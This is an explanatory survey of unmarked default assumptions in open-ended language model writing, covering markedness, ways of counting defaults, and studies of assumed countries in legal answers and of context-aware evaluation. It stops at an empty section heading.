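# Detecting unmarked default assumptions in open-ended language model writing

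## What a default assumption is and why it is hard to see

A default assumption is a detail that a language model supplies when the prompt leaves it open. People seldom describe their whole situation before they ask for a story, a plan or advice, so the model assumes a country, a kind of household, an income or a way of earning it, usually without saying so. Much of the research on bias in language models concerns groups named in the prompt or the answer, but default assumptions go unnamed in both. This makes them awkward to study, since the text may contain no word that identifies them.

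Here is a constructed example, with a constructed answer. A user types "Plan a week of dinners for my family" and nothing more. The model replies with seven dishes, Monday to Sunday: baked salmon with green beans, tacos, pasta and a salad, and so on up to a roast chicken. Below them it puts one shopping list for the weekend and a tip about letting the kids fill their own tacos. It's a perfectly good answer for some households. Those households have:

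- at least one adult and some children, who live together and sit down to eat at the same hour
- a kitchen of their own, with an oven, a hob and a fridge that holds a week of food
- a supermarket within reach that stocks fresh salmon, and most likely a car to bring seven dinners home in
- the money for all seven on the day of the shop
- somebody with forty free minutes every evening, presumably the person typing
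- no fast that week, no allergy worth asking about, and the habit of eating the big hot meal in the evening

Almost none of this is in the prompt. A family that shares a hostel kitchen with five others would need a different plan, and so would a mother who is paid by the day. A prompt like this is *underspecified*, meaning that the best answer depends on facts it does not include.

### Where the idea comes from

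The term *unmarked* comes from linguistics. In the 1930s Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, of the Prague School, described pairs of sounds in which one member has a property, such as nasality, and the other lacks it. They called the member with the property marked and the other unmarked. Jakobson extended the idea to grammatical meaning in 1932. For example, "lioness" specifies that the animal is female, while "lion" leaves the sex open. "How old are you?" and "how young are you?" differ in the same way, since only someone who asks the second question presupposes anything about the answer. Later writers applied the distinction to people and customs. A default assumption is *unmarked* when the writer treats it as normal and therefore leaves it unsaid, as when English speakers say "nurse" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man.

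Hearers usually fill in what an unmarked word leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* describes one explanation from the linguist Stephen Levinson, who proposed that hearers rely on a few rules of thumb. One is "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified", so someone who hears "nurse" pictures a typical nurse. Another, "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal", helps explain why writers leave their assumptions unstated. If the dinner plan opened with "provided that you own an oven", the reader would wonder what sort of kitchen the writer had in mind. Omitting the condition avoids that distraction but also hides the assumption.

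What counts as unmarked depends on the audience. On a vegetarian forum, a recipe without meat needs no label, but people warn each other if a recipe contains chicken.

In artificial intelligence, the idea dates to Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). Minsky proposed that a mind or a program understands a new situation by retrieving a *frame* from memory, which is a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party or a certain kind of living room. The top levels of the frame hold what is always true of such situations. The lower levels have slots for the particulars, with conditions on what can fill each one. Minsky conjectured that every slot in a stored frame already holds a default value, attached loosely so that anything that fits the actual situation better can replace it. In his example, someone who reads "John kicked the ball" pictures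 a ball with a particular size, colour and weight, perhaps those of a ball they once owned.

Minsky expected these defaults to influence people's judgements most when outside influences on the choice are weak, and a ten-word prompt is a fairly weak influence on a thousand-word answer. He thought well-chosen defaults were a useful store of ready-made plans, but that badly chosen ones could become "paralyzing collections of irrational biases".

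Defaults are harder to find in a language model than in a frame, because a person wrote the frame. Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* surveys the kinds of default reasoning in AI and includes default assignments to variables, which a programmer can look up in the program. A language model learned its defaults from text and has no table of slots to inspect, so researchers have to infer them from what it writes or from its internal activity.

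A later text by Minsky, *Default Assumptions*, which uses the example of John throwing a ball, adds that people aren't very surprised when these guesses turn out wrong, because they held them only weakly. This seems right for guesses about a ball but wrong for guesses about a doctor. In an old riddle, retold in the Los Angeles Times' *Why does ‘CEO’ mean ‘white male’?* (2012), a train hits a car with a father and son inside. The father dies, paramedics take the boy to hospital, and the doctor there refuses to operate because the boy is the doctor's own son. People still suggest alien abduction before it occurs to them that the doctor is the boy's mother.

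One plausible explanation for the difference is that people drop a default easily when someone contradicts it outright, for example by telling them the ball was red. The riddle contains no such contradiction, so listeners have to work out for themselves that they assumed something. The story never says the doctor is male, so they can't find the assumption by rereading it. The dinner plan is more like the riddle. A user who adds "we have no oven" will probably get a decent plan that doesn't need one, but she first has to notice that the plan assumed an oven and that this is the assumption that matters for her.

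Several writers have looked for ways to make people notice default assumptions. Douglas Hofstadter wrote about them in a November 1982 *Scientific American* column, which ProQuest lists under the title "'Default assumptions' and their effects on writing and thinking". In *Metamagical Themas*, his book of essays, he also placed a chapter on default words and images right before a satire, *A Person Paper on Purity in Language*. The satire imagines an English that uses "white" the way real English uses "man", and its narrator finds complaints about this ridiculous. The narrator protests that nobody in "whis right mind" could think an old proverb applied only to white people. This usage jars even readers who never noticed "he" being used for everybody. Hofstadter's method is to keep the sentence, swap the attribute, and see whether something that used to go unnoticed now sounds wrong.

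The linguist George Lakoff (1987) tested for default assumptions using the word "but", which signals a clash with what the listener expects. In sentences modeled on his, "She is a mother, but she has a job" sounds normal, while "She is a mother, but she stays at home with the children" sounds odd because staying at home doesn't clash with what the listener expects of a mother. So the default mother is one who stays at home, or was to Lakoff in the 1980s. Similarly, in the dinner request, "it's for my family, but we have no oven" sounds normal, while "it's for my family, but we have an oven" sounds odd.

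In *The Scientific Basis of Categorization Studies*, a blogger who had used the "but" test in an earlier post points out that it relies on one speaker's sense of what sounds strange, which other speakers may not share. A laboratory version would measure reaction times. In 1973 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had people press a key for "true" or "false" as sentences appeared. Adults took an average of 1,012 milliseconds for central members of a category ("a robin is a bird") and 1,061 for peripheral ones ("an ostrich is a bird"). The difference was small but significant, and other laboratories can repeat the procedure. The blogger knew of nobody who had timed the sentences about mothers, so the evidence for the default mother still rests on introspection. Even with reaction times, somebody would have to think of the stay-at-home mother before putting her in a test sentence.

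### Counting a default

A language model permits something that Lakoff could not do with his own ear, which is to put the same request a hundred times over and count. Write x for the prompt and A for an attribute that x leaves open. Draw n outputs. A reader labels each one with the value of A that the output fixes, or with "open" if it fixes none. The reader can be a person or another language model, which researchers then call an LLM judge. The share of outputs that fix A at the value a is

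$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of outputs that fix } A \text{ at } a}{n}$$

and the shares for all the values, together with the share left open, add up to 1.

The table shows invented counts for 100 dinner plans. The attribute is the family's money for food, which is "ample" if the household can pay for the week's food in one go without strain and "tight" if it can't. If a plan contains several signs, the reader classifies it by the most explicit one.

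| What the reader finds in the plan | Food money | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| A statement: set aside $180 for Sunday's shop | ample | 4 |
| Telling details: salmon, pine nuts, good olive oil | ample | 21 |
| No statement or details, but one list for one big shop | ample | 43 |
| Lentils, "budget-friendly" in the title, three small shops | tight | 5 |
| Nothing that settles it | open | 27 |

p(ample | x) is 0.68, p(tight | x) is 0.05, and the remaining 27% of the plans assume neither. The 68% is how often a user receives a plan that assumes "ample." Among the plans that assume one or the other, 68 of 73, or 93%, assume "ample." This second figure measures how strongly the model favors "ample" when its plan makes an assumption. A researcher who publishes only the 93% hides that about a quarter of the plans would suit any user.

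The top rows of the table correspond to the forms a default can take. In 4 plans the value is *stated*. In 21 it is *implied*. No sentence mentions money, but a reader who knows what salmon costs where the user lives (another open attribute) can infer the value from the ingredients. In 43 it is *required*. The plan may use only rice, eggs and cabbage, but it still works only for a family that can pay for seven dinners on a Sunday. To see this, the reader has to ask who couldn't follow the plan, and no particular word prompts that question.

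A keyword count finds mostly the cases that are stated outright. Suppose the researcher searches the 100 plans for "budget", "afford" and dollar signs, then sorts the hits by hand. She finds the 4 plans that mention a sum of money. She also finds all 5 frugal plans, because a writer who is planning for a family without much money tends to say so. By her count, slightly more plans assume tight money than ample money, 5 to 4, but a full reading finds 68 that assume ample money and 5 that assume tight money. The reason is markedness, the tendency to name an unusual value and leave the usual one unstated, which makes a keyword search over-represent the exceptions.

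Recognising an assumption in forms other than statements takes judgement. In the same 100 texts, p(ample | x) is 0.04 if the reader counts only statements, 0.25 if they also count telling details, and 0.68 if they count requirements as well. A figure for a default therefore means little without the rule the reader used to label the outputs. Two careful readers will disagree most about requirements.

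Estimates of how often a model gives a value are also subject to sampling noise. With 100 outputs, a share of 0.68 has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A sample of that size can also miss rare values entirely. If a model gives a value 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that the value won't appear in 100 outputs (0.97 to the hundredth power), so its absence doesn't show that the model never gives it.

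The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on language use "default meaning" for the statistically common reading, the predictable one, the salient one, or the one that hearers retrieve automatically. The share p(a | x) measures only how common a value is, for one model and one prompt. It must be estimated again when either changes, for example when "cheap" is added before "dinners" or the prompt is written in Tamil.

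### What a default is not

If a user asks for a week of dinners for "my Mexican family" and the model suggests tacos every night, it is stereotyping a named group. A researcher can catch this by changing the name of the group and comparing the answers. With a default assumption, the prompt names no group, so there is no name to change. A model can have one fault without the other. It might write thoughtful, unclichéd plans for every family whose background is stated and still suggest salmon to everyone else.

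Not every addition to the prompt is a default. If a user asks for a way to use up the Thanksgiving turkey, the prompt contains good evidence that she lives in North America, and planning for that is a reasonable inference. The word "family" is also evidence that more than one person will be eating. The distinction is less clear when the evidence lies outside the prompt. Most people who type the dinner request in English may well own an oven. If so, assuming an oven is still a default, because the prompt left it open, but it is also a good guess, so a default is not necessarily a mistake.

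It is tempting to say that the model should simply match the population, but for advice this doesn't work very well. Say that 70 of every 100 families who ask have ample money and 30 do not. A model that always plans for ample money fits 70 families and fails 30. A model that picks "ample" at random 70% of the time fits 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of them and fails 42. It does spread the failures around: 21 of the better-off families and 21 of the poorer ones get the wrong plan, where the first model failed every poor family and nobody else. Whether that is fairer is debatable, and it is certainly less useful. Both models would do better to ask, or to say in a line what they took for granted. (For a story the sum has no clear meaning, since no reader has to cook from it.)

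A default assumption is also different from a lack of variety. A model may produce the same seven dishes every time, but if they are one-pot dishes with cheap ingredients, they may suit nearly any kitchen. Another model might draw on forty cuisines and never repeat a dish, yet write only plans that require an oven. A researcher who counts distinct dishes would rate the second model highly, even though p(oven | x) is 1.

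### Searching without a list

Everything in the table depends on someone having thought of food money. In a *closed-list audit* like this one, the researcher picks the axes, meaning the attributes on which to compare outputs (commonly gender, country and income), before reading any output, and then measures each. The advantages are that the numbers are definite and other people can repeat the audit, including on next year's model, and compare the results.

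An audit that checks a fixed list of attributes misses assumptions that aren't on the list. For the dinner plans, a sensible list might include gender, ethnicity, religion, age, income and country, and it would turn up plenty. But it would miss the assumptions that the household has a fridge, that it shops once a week, that everyone at the table eats the same dish, and that the evening meal is the one that needs planning. The audit's results would look the same for a model that made none of these assumptions, because the results table doesn't show which attributes went unmeasured.

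*Open discovery* is the attempt to find assumptions without starting from a list of axes. This is difficult because any dinner plan rests on an unlimited number of assumptions, and most of them, such as that the family has teeth, are of no interest. Somebody has to decide which ones matter, and that requires a view about what matters. This is one reason some researchers argue that no search avoids using categories entirely.

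The natural way to find an unlisted assumption is to read the outputs and notice it, but readers often share these assumptions, which is why they get stuck on the riddle about the doctor. A researcher with a fridge at home is unlikely to notice when an output assumes that everyone has one. An LLM judge may not help much, because it was trained on much of the same text and could well share the default it is supposed to find.

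Contrast helps with this, as it did for Hofstadter and Lakoff. A researcher can send the bare prompt, then the prompt with "we can pay for everything on Sunday" added, then the prompt with "my wages come in daily" added. If the plans for the bare prompt resemble those for the Sunday version and differ from those for the daily-wages version, ample money is the default. She doesn't have to decide what the ingredient list in each plan implies. This is more or less the "but" test, except that she counts plans instead of judging how a sentence sounds. It has the same weakness, because she has to think of daily wages before she can test for them.

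The last difficulty is that researchers have no complete list of a model's defaults to check their findings against. A researcher who has found thirty defaults in a model's dinner plans does not know how many she has missed. She can partly address this by training a known assumption into a model and checking whether her method finds it, but this tests the method only on assumptions that someone has already thought of.

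## Legal questions that name no country

The assumed country is one of the easier defaults to detect. A detailed answer about income tax will eventually mention a specific country's tax office, whereas a dinner plan can assume an oven without any particular word revealing it. Legal questions are therefore well suited to a closed-list audit with a single axis.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) audited seven language models by asking about taxes, labor protection, health care, pensions and similar matters without naming a country, and recording which country's rules the answers described. They asked each question in both English and Mandarin Chinese to find out whether models treat the language of a question as a sign of where the user lives. Language is often a poor sign of this, since a Chinese student in Toronto, for example, may well ask about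 Canadian taxes in Chinese.

### Taking the country out of the question

The 60 prompts are short noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Patient rights and informed consent rules". Wang and Suresh chose the topics by going through collections of legal questions and several international frameworks, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote each topic as a phrase and removed by hand the names of countries, statutes and agencies, along with terms specific to one place. For example, "Social assistance for low-income households" could be about almost anywhere, whereas a phrase about Medicaid would point to the US. A bilingual researcher wrote the Chinese versions and checked that the two phrases in each pair meant the same thing.

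Removing every cue about the country is hard. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor". One of them suggests a country other than the US, because it is about value-added or consumption tax and the US has no value-added tax.

The Chinese prompts contain more hints about which country is meant. They are in Simplified characters, which *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains are used mainly in mainland China and also in Singapore and Malaysia. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters. One prompt asks about *xingzheng fuyi* ("administrative reconsideration"), the name of a procedure in mainland law. Taiwan's comparable procedure has another name. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, raises the possibility that the choice of script alone changes a model's answers, but does not test it. Running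 the same 60 prompts in Traditional characters would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of these hints.

Four of the models come from US companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Wang and Suresh ran every prompt under three conditions, which differ in the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's message:

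- no added system prompt
- a "helpful" prompt: "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question directly and concisely."
- a prompt that demands one answer: "Answer the question directly. Give only one answer: state your single best response."

None of these prompts mentions a place. The audit ran 60 prompts once on each of seven models, in two languages and under three conditions, which produced 2,520 answers. The shares below are therefore shares of topics and models, and don't show how often a model would change its answer if asked the same question twice.

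### Labelling an answer that never says where it is

One annotator, fluent in both languages, labelled all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them. Wang and Suresh used a person because an LLM judge may share the default it is supposed to detect. The label records which country's rules the answer mainly relies on, even if the answer doesn't name that country. An answer that gives federal tax brackets and mentions the IRS, the American tax agency, is labelled "US". One that refers to China's State Council is labelled "China", and one that refers to HMRC, the British tax authority, is labelled "Other". An answer that sets American and Chinese tax brackets side by side is "Multiple", and one that says only that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates is "Generic". A sixth label covers refusals and answers that miss the topic.

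A second bilingual coder labelled 150 of the answers independently and agreed with the annotator on 125 of them, or 83.3%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The study's kappa is 0.78, which most researchers would call substantial. When the labels are reduced to whether or not the answer relies on a single country, kappa is 0.72. About half the answers in the audit rely on one, so p_e is near 0.5 and a kappa of 0.72 implies roughly 21 disagreements in 150. Most of the 25 disagreements were therefore probably about whether an answer assumed a country rather than which one.

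The labels don't distinguish answers that state which country they assume from answers that don't. An answer that opens with "In the United States" and one that starts by explaining IRS forms both count as US, but a reader in Toronto can see immediately that the first doesn't cover Canada. The figures therefore show how often a model assumed a country, but not how often it did so without saying so.

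The audit's labels also cover only assumptions about country. An account of unemployment insurance labeled "Generic" may still assume that the reader has a written contract and a legal right to work, and the audit has no label for those assumptions.

### What the answers assumed

The table pools all seven models, and each row covers 420 answers. The counts were calculated from the percentages that Wang and Suresh published for the two groups of models.

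| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 99 | 15 | 5 | 194 | 107 |
| None added | Chinese | 4 | 214 | 1 | 52 | 149 |
| Helpful | English | 106 | 3 | 3 | 118 | 190 |
| Helpful | Chinese | 6 | 190 | 1 | 40 | 183 |
| One answer | English | 313 | 3 | 67 | 2 | 35 |
| One answer | Chinese | 10 | 224 | 4 | 2 | 180 |

With no added system prompt, 72% of the answers to English prompts compare countries or stay general, and only 24% assume the US. About half of the answers to Chinese prompts assume China, and hardly any assume another country.

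When the system prompt requires a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts adopt a US framework and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts adopt a Chinese one. The requirement has a much larger effect in English, where it more than triples the US share, than in Chinese, where it adds ten answers to a share that was already 51%.

Wang and Suresh summarise the effect of language as a *language gap*. For the US framework, it is the share of answers that assume the US when the prompt is in English, minus the same share when the prompt is in Chinese:

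$$\Delta_{\text{US}} = p(\text{US} \mid \text{English}) - p(\text{US} \mid \text{Chinese})$$

The gap for China is the share of answers that assume China when the prompt is in Chinese, minus the share that do so when it is in English. A gap of zero would mean that the language made no difference. When told to give one answer, the four US-developed models assumed the US in 69.6% of their answers to English prompts and in none of their answers to Chinese ones, so their gap for the US is 69.6 percentage points. With no added system prompt, it is 28.3 points.

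Both gaps are positive in all seven models under all three conditions, which is about as strong as evidence for their direction can be with only seven models. The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Wang and Suresh resampled their models and prompts 5,000 times and recalculated the gaps each time. The 95% interval for the 69.6-point gap is 55.8 to 81.7. For the same four models' 57.9-point China gap, it is 20.4 to 84.6.

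The developer's country seems to matter much less than the language of the question. When asked in English for one answer, the Chinese companies' models assumed the US in 81.1% of cases, more often than the American companies' models did.

Wang and Suresh measured the difference a user would see when typing the same question in one language or the other. They do not claim that language causes the difference. The wording of the translations, the models' training text, the preferences of the people who rated the models' answers, or hidden instructions from the provider may contribute. English web text comes disproportionately from American settings, so a phrase like "income tax" has probably appeared very often near mentions of American institutions. The study's design can't test this training-text explanation against the others.

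### Does pressure reveal a default or create one?

Hedging hides a model's default because the model doesn't have to choose. If it lists the unemployment rules of five countries, nobody can tell which country it would have picked for a user who wanted only one. When the model is told to give a single answer, comparisons of several countries fall from 194 to 2 in English. Models may well get similar instructions outside the laboratory, for example from a developer who wants short replies for a phone app.

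Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raised a serious objection to learning about a model this way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* examined how researchers use a questionnaire of 62 political propositions that offers no neutral option. Many models declined to pick a side, so researchers added instructions that made them. Röttger and colleagues argued that a side a model takes only when forced is poor evidence about the model. On about one proposition in three, the two models they examined most closely mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed when they wrote freely. Those models are old now, but the argument doesn't depend on them. According to *GYROval* (2026), a newer benchmark of cultural values, forced choice changes models' answers, though researchers dispute in which direction.

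Wang and Suresh partly answer this objection, since they also ran the audit without the pressure and the results leaned in the same direction. But the mix of countries among the committed answers changed under pressure, which doesn't fit the idea that pressure only reveals a fixed preference. If it did, the hedged answers would have split among countries in about the same proportions as the answers that were already committed.

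The mix of countries that models assumed changed when they were told to give one answer. Among the US-developed models' single-country answers in English, the share that assumed the US fell from 95.9% with no added system prompt to 75.9% under the demand for one answer. Answers that assumed some third country rose from 2 in 240 to 51. Perhaps these models had hedged most on topics where the US was not the obvious choice, such as value-added tax or cross-border data transfers, and chose Britain or the European Union when they had to commit. The China-developed models shifted toward the US instead. Of their 180 English answers, the number that assumed the US rose from 29 to 146, while the number that assumed China fell from 14 to one.

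In Chinese, the demand for a single answer hardly forced the models to choose a country, because a general description is also a single answer. Comparisons nearly vanished, but general answers rose from 149 to 180. Among the China-developed models, the share that assumed China fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, the same share as under the "helpful" prompt. Both added prompts ask for a direct answer, and the helpful one also asks for a concise one. A shorter answer is less likely to mention a ministry or a statute, so some of the fall may reflect the length of the answers rather than a change in what the models assumed.

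Requiring one answer therefore partly reveals a default and partly produces one. On these prompts, an English speaker would get American rules 24% of the time from a model with no added instruction, and 74.5% of the time from a product built to give one answer. Neither number is the model's "true" default. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims like these to the setting in which they were measured.

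Wang and Suresh say that their prompts are probes, not a sample of what people ask. Nobody knows how often people type only "Tax filing and payment procedures". A real user may mention a city or a visa, or add the country in a second message.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot answers to English queries from real users. About 9% of answers without web search, and 13% with it, relied on American laws, institutions or norms although the query gave no sign of a country. Both rates are below 24% partly because the queries are so varied, and a question about high-protein foods gives a model little reason to assume a legal system. The true rates could also be somewhat higher, because the LLM judge that labelled the answers found only about three quarters of the failures that human labels identified for the study's criteria.

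### Assuming or asking

One defense of the models is that language is evidence of location. Most people who write in Simplified characters live in mainland China, and a model that ignored this would often annoy them with a needless question. Wang and Suresh accept that frequent questions are a burden, and point out that newcomers who don't yet know the local terms may find them hardest to answer.

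However, how well a prompt's language indicates the user's country depends on who uses the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not officially offered their chatbots in mainland China, so people who write to them in Chinese are more likely than Chinese speakers in general to live elsewhere. Yet the four American companies' models assumed China in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts, even with no added system prompt. English is also weak evidence of the user's country, because so many countries use it.

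The trade can be put as a small sum. Let s be the share of users who live in the country that the model assumes, L the cost to a user of an answer for the wrong country, and c the cost of answering one question. Assuming costs (1 − s)L on average, and asking costs c, so asking is better when

$$(1 - s)L > c$$

If nine in ten users live in the assumed country, asking which country a user lives in is worthwhile when a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as the inconvenience of being asked. Picking a country from a list takes a few seconds, whereas a person who misses a filing deadline can lose their claim. Asking seems worthwhile for most of the topics in this audit, even when language is a rather good guide to the user's country, but it clearly isn't for a question about protein.

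An average also hides that the errors fall on the same people every time, as they did with the dinner plans that assumed ample money. Here those people are migrants, international students and others who live under one country's rules and think in another country's language. They may also be the least able to notice the error, since someone who arrived last month can't be expected to know which agencies serve them.

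Some of the possible harm is severe. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), attorneys reviewed chatbots' answers to people with legal problems under US law. They found that the chatbots gave advice without first collecting essential facts. Some of the immigration advice would have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them. Wang and Suresh didn't study users, so the link between a wrong default and this kind of harm is an inference.

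A model can also answer at once and state what it assumed. Escher and colleagues give an example. They asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, and the reply began "Assuming you're in California". That is useful to a reader in Ohio as well as to one in Toronto, because employment rules differ between US states and "the US" would have been too coarse. (The researchers work at Berkeley and used a university web interface, so the model may have had some hint of where they were.)

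Stating an assumption doesn't make the answer fit the reader's situation. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to agents that search the web and write long reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that never mentioned a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps, which would explain the larger loss even if stating assumptions does no harm. The scores also measure how well a report answers the original, complete question, so they don't count the benefit of a warning that would prompt a reader in Toronto to ask again.

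Models have rarely asked clarifying questions unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions with more than one reasonable reading, including some whose answer depends on the country. When asked directly whether such a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguity more than half the time. When simply given the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and newer assistants may ask more. The audit by Wang and Suresh can't show whether they do, because it has no separate label for answers that ask which country the user means.

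A question about location can take very little effort to answer. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, built a system that has users select their location first and then offers options for the other facts it needs. Further questions take time and can also put users' privacy at risk. Escher and colleagues found chatbots that asked for sensitive information they didn't need, and what a migrant tells a company about her immigration status isn't protected as it would be if she told a lawyer.

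Asking a clarifying question may also make users check the answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either answered straight away or first asked two questions about their preferences. Some of the answers contained a planted mistake. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Similarly, a user who has just told a chatbot that she lives in Canada might check the Canadian filing deadline it gives her less carefully. The decisions in the experiment included buying earbuds and choosing an apartment, so it is unclear whether the effect would be as strong for a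 tax return.

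## Everyday questions judged for different users

Everyday advice may assume something as important as a comfortable salary, but it seldom contains a clue as obvious as the name of a tax office. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give a judge the same answer with descriptions of different possible users and ask how well it serves each one. The model wrote the answer without being told who the user was, so the users the answer suits show what kind of user the model assumed.

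### From a question to a set of users

Malaviya and colleagues started with 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. GPT-4o classed 76% of the queries as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, and a query could belong to more than one type.

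Malaviya and colleagues then gave each query to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with the same instructions: judge whether knowing more about the user would help and, if so, write up to ten follow-up questions, each with a short list of plausible answers. The models were told to include a question only if different answers called for different responses. All three models marked 1,881 queries as needing context. For each of these, the researchers picked one model's questions at random, had all three models vote on them, and kept those that every model marked as important, which left about nine per query.

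One of the queries was "Give me a sample 5-day itinerary for a Switzerland holiday, starting from Basel." The follow-up questions included these:

- What is your budget? (economy, mid-range, luxury)
- Which activities interest you most? (outdoor, cultural, historical sites, relaxation)
- Who is travelling? (one person, a couple, a family, a group of friends)

GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with each other. Together the answers form a *context*, a rough sketch of one user, such as a family on an economy budget who like the outdoors. These three questions alone allow 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 different contexts.

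To check the questions, Malaviya and colleagues recruited 251 people online and had three of them review the material for each of 154 queries. A majority of reviewers considered about 76% of the questions important, and found about 90% of the answer lists realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. This is decent evidence that the questions make sense to people, but weaker evidence that they cover everything that matters, because nobody was asked to name missing questions. For example, the check would not reveal that all three models had left out a question about whether a traveller uses a wheelchair.

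### One itinerary under three conditions

Suppose two models answer the Swiss query with these invented itineraries. Itinerary A has hotels in Lucerne and Interlaken, a famous mountain railway and a spa afternoon, in a neat table. Itinerary B has hostels, lakeside walks and picnics, in one long paragraph.

In the usual evaluation, the judge sees the query and the two itineraries. She has no reason to care about the cost and probably picks A, perhaps because of the table.

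Now the judge also sees the sketch of the family on an economy budget. The itineraries haven't changed, but B is clearly better for them. Neither model was given the sketch, so B suits the family only because of what its model assumed about the unstated budget. If the sketch described a couple who want luxury, A would win. If one model's answers to hundreds of queries suit well-off users better than poor ones, its default user is probably well off.

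In the last condition, the models also see the sketch and write new itineraries based on it. The judge now measures how well each model adapts to a family with little money. This is useful, but it can't reveal a default, because the prompt no longer leaves the budget open.

### What the context changed

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models in this way. Three people judged each of 100 queries per pair under each condition. Five LLM judges, none of them from the pair being judged, did the same for all 1,881 queries. The table gives the percentage of queries each model won, in the order listed in the first column. The rest were ties.

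| Pair | Judges | No context | Context for judge only | Context for judge and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40, 49 | 41, 51 | 53, 33 |
| | LLM judges | 39, 53 | 54, 46 | 68, 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59, 38 | 46, 36 | 56, 24 |
| | LLM judges | 47, 47 | 45, 55 | 75, 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39, 54 | 37, 50 | 49, 34 |
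| | LLM judges | 55, 39 | 47, 53 | 64, 36 |

When only the judges had the context, LLM judges changed their favourite in all three pairs, although one of the leads they overturned was tiny. Human judges kept the same favourite in all three, but changed it in two when the models had the context too. So the most striking result, that a description of the user can reverse a ranking of unchanged answers, depends on LLM judges.

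The LLM judges' instructions also changed with the context. Without context, the judges chose the better response. With context, they first had to check each follow-up answer against each response, then prefer the response that covered more of the answers. Some of the reversal may come from this checklist.

Context also made judges agree more often, by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. The agreement figure is the share of judges who side with the majority, which makes it look higher than it is. Three people who tossed a coin between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so they would score

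$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 100\% + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 66.7\% = 75\%$$

The real judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the chance figure somewhat. Even so, their scores of 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it aren't clearly better than guessing. People seem to find it hard to say which of two competent answers suits a user better, even when they know who the user is.

### Whom the default answer suits

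Comparing two models' answers shows which one fits a user better, but both might fit badly. Malaviya and colleagues therefore rated single answers to look for a default. They also replaced the generated questions with a fixed list of 12 attributes, including expertise, age group, region, culture, gender and economic situation. This part of the study is a closed-list audit, like the audit of assumed countries.

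For each attribute, GPT-4o searched 23,935 queries for ones where the attribute mattered and the query left it open. It then answered up to 1,000 of them with no context. Gemini 1.5 Pro read each answer and rated its relevance from 1 to 5 for every kind of user on the list. For a kind of user v, the average rating is

$$\bar{r}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i, v)$$

where y_i is the answer to the i-th query and r is the judge's rating. If the average for high-income users is above the average for low-income users, the answers lean towards people with money.

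By this measure, GPT-4o's answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also best suited people in Western cultural contexts, people with middle-to-high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a potential lean towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) contexts. Their 2025 blog post on the work is less careful and states the bias as a fact in a heading.

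The paper's wording is more accurate. The 12 attributes cover "Western" and "rich" fairly directly, but none is about schooling, industry or democracy. The result also comes from one model, with ratings from one LLM judge.

To check the judge's ratings, Malaviya and colleagues had people rate answers to 75 queries for age, culture and economic situation. They compared the two sets of ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for economic situation. The finding about income is therefore the least certain, though it may be the most important for anybody following a plan. Malaviya and colleagues say the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and the judge. Their studies mostly recruited people living in the US or the UK, who may therefore share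 some of the defaults in question.

### Can the method find an assumption nobody listed?

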